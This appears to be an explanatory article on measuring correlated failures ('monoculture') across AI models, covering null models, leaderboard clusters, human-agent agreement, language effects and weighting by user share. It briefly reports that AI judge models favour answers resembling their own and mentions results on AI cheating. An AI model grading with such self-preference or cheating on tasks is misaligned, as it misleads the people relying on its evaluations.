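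The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that did not follow accuracy. A breakdown by type of question didn't explain the clusters either, so they did not appear to reflect different skills. They corresponded more closely to the models' makers and families. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face. They reject the null model with two abilities for this leaderboard because its second ability would absorb the similarity they want to detect. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on their having ruled out specialization, which might not follow the leaderboard's question categories.

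### Questions that are hard for some and easy for others

A test of AI agents that search collections of documents supports Toups and colleagues' objection that what is hard for one group may be easy for another. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares which of 500 questions various agents and people answered correctly. Agents of similar ability had a chance-adjusted agreement of about 0.4 to 0.6. Agreement between people and agents was only 0.06 to 0.24, although their overall accuracy was similar. At least 70% of the models solved 24 of the 86 questions that people got wrong. Some of the human errors were probably lapses of attention, which would lower the agreement without showing that the questions were hard for people.

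A question's difficulty also changes with language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates how hard the same questions are for language models in up to 11 languages. On a set of school mathematics problems, the difficulty rankings for pairs of languages have an average correlation of only about 0.5. A null model that uses difficulties estimated in English could therefore predict too much agreement on some questions in Bengali and too little on others.

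Researchers could compare AI systems with people instead of using a null model, but they would still have to choose which people. In Toups and colleagues' study, the two dermatologists' mistakes were more alike than the two AI models' mistakes, so the models look too similar compared with independent systems but fairly varied compared with these doctors. Two doctors trained in different countries might have given a different result. For wedding toasts, the comparison could be with professional speechwriters, thirty friends of the couple, or people who copy a toast from a website. Jo and colleagues point out that such a comparison also requires a view of how diverse people ought to be.

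The number of systems also matters. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Adding a model to a group cannot increase the number of people whom every model fails, so this result does not contradict the higher rates that Toups and colleagues found for groups of three. Someone with access to only three of the 50 models could still be failed by all three.

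### Matching the comparison to its purpose

Jo and colleagues recommend three steps for anyone who measures monoculture:

1. Choose a varied set of models and questions, decide which null models are reasonable, and justify both choices. The central decision is which kinds of agreement count as expected and which are part of the problem.
2. Repeat the analysis with each reasonable null model. A conclusion that survives all of them is defensible.
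3. If the results differ, look for the reason, for example by checking whether models that agree have the same developer.

They want researchers to use theory to choose the null model, because the data can't show which one is right. A more flexible model always fits at least as well, so choosing by fit alone would tend to favor a null model under which the agreement no longer looks excessive.

"Subjective" in the paper's title does not mean that every answer is equally good. Many disputes come from using one comparison for several purposes, and some purposes need no null model:

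| What someone wants to know | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| How many people does every system fail? | None, since the count itself is the answer |
| Would a second model catch the first one's mistakes? | The share of the first model's mistakes that the second also makes |
| Do shared training data or components cause shared mistakes? | Models that differ in those components, on questions of known difficulty |
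| Has AI made decisions more uniform? | The people or systems that made the decisions before |

Toups and colleagues similarly argue that the cause of a shared failure does not change its effect on people. If every speech recognizer fails on someone's speech, that person is equally excluded whether the cause is background noise or similar training data. The cause does matter for the remedy, because switching to systems with different training data would do little to prevent failures caused by noise.

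When one model grades another, a developer may also not need to know why the two agree. Goel and colleagues found that, among equally accurate models, all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The developer can respond by choosing a less similar judge.

### Counting users instead of models

Leaderboard studies usually give every model equal weight, including models that hardly anyone uses. Suppose one model has 80% of users and another has 20%. The chance that two randomly chosen users have the same model is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, compared with 50% if the market were evenly split. More generally, if *wᵢ* is model *i*'s share of users and *Aᵢⱼ* is how often an answer from model *i* agrees with one from model *j*, the agreement between two random users is:

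Σ *wᵢwⱼAᵢⱼ*, summed over every *i* and *j*, including *i* = *j*

If two answers from the same model match 90% of the time and answers from different models match 50% of the time, two random users with a 68% chance of sharing a model would get the same answer 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 77% of the time. A comparison between the two models would show only 50% agreement because it leaves out users who share a model, and most of the agreement would come from them.

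Weighting every model equally can also distort estimates of how hard questions are. If a leaderboard lists 100 variants of one model and one version each of ten others, the variants largely determine which questions count as hard. The variants' shared mistakes will then look normal, even if few people use any of these variants.

Weighting by use requires data that are only partly public. HELM and Hugging Face publish models' answers to individual questions, so several teams could analyze the same results. User totals are available for some chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, but they can't be converted into market shares because they cover different dates and periods and many people may use both. The totals also don't show how a company divides requests among its models, or how many people use the same model through other companies' products. Collections such as WildChat show what users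 asked, but only for the models and people they cover.

A developer could help by including a cross-model measure in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model. It would have to run other companies' models on the same questions as its own and report how often all the models failed on the same ones. Listing each model's failure rate would not be enough, as Gray Swan's results on cheating illustrate. The developer would also have to publish the individual answers so that others could repeat the calculation with a different null model or with weights for actual use.
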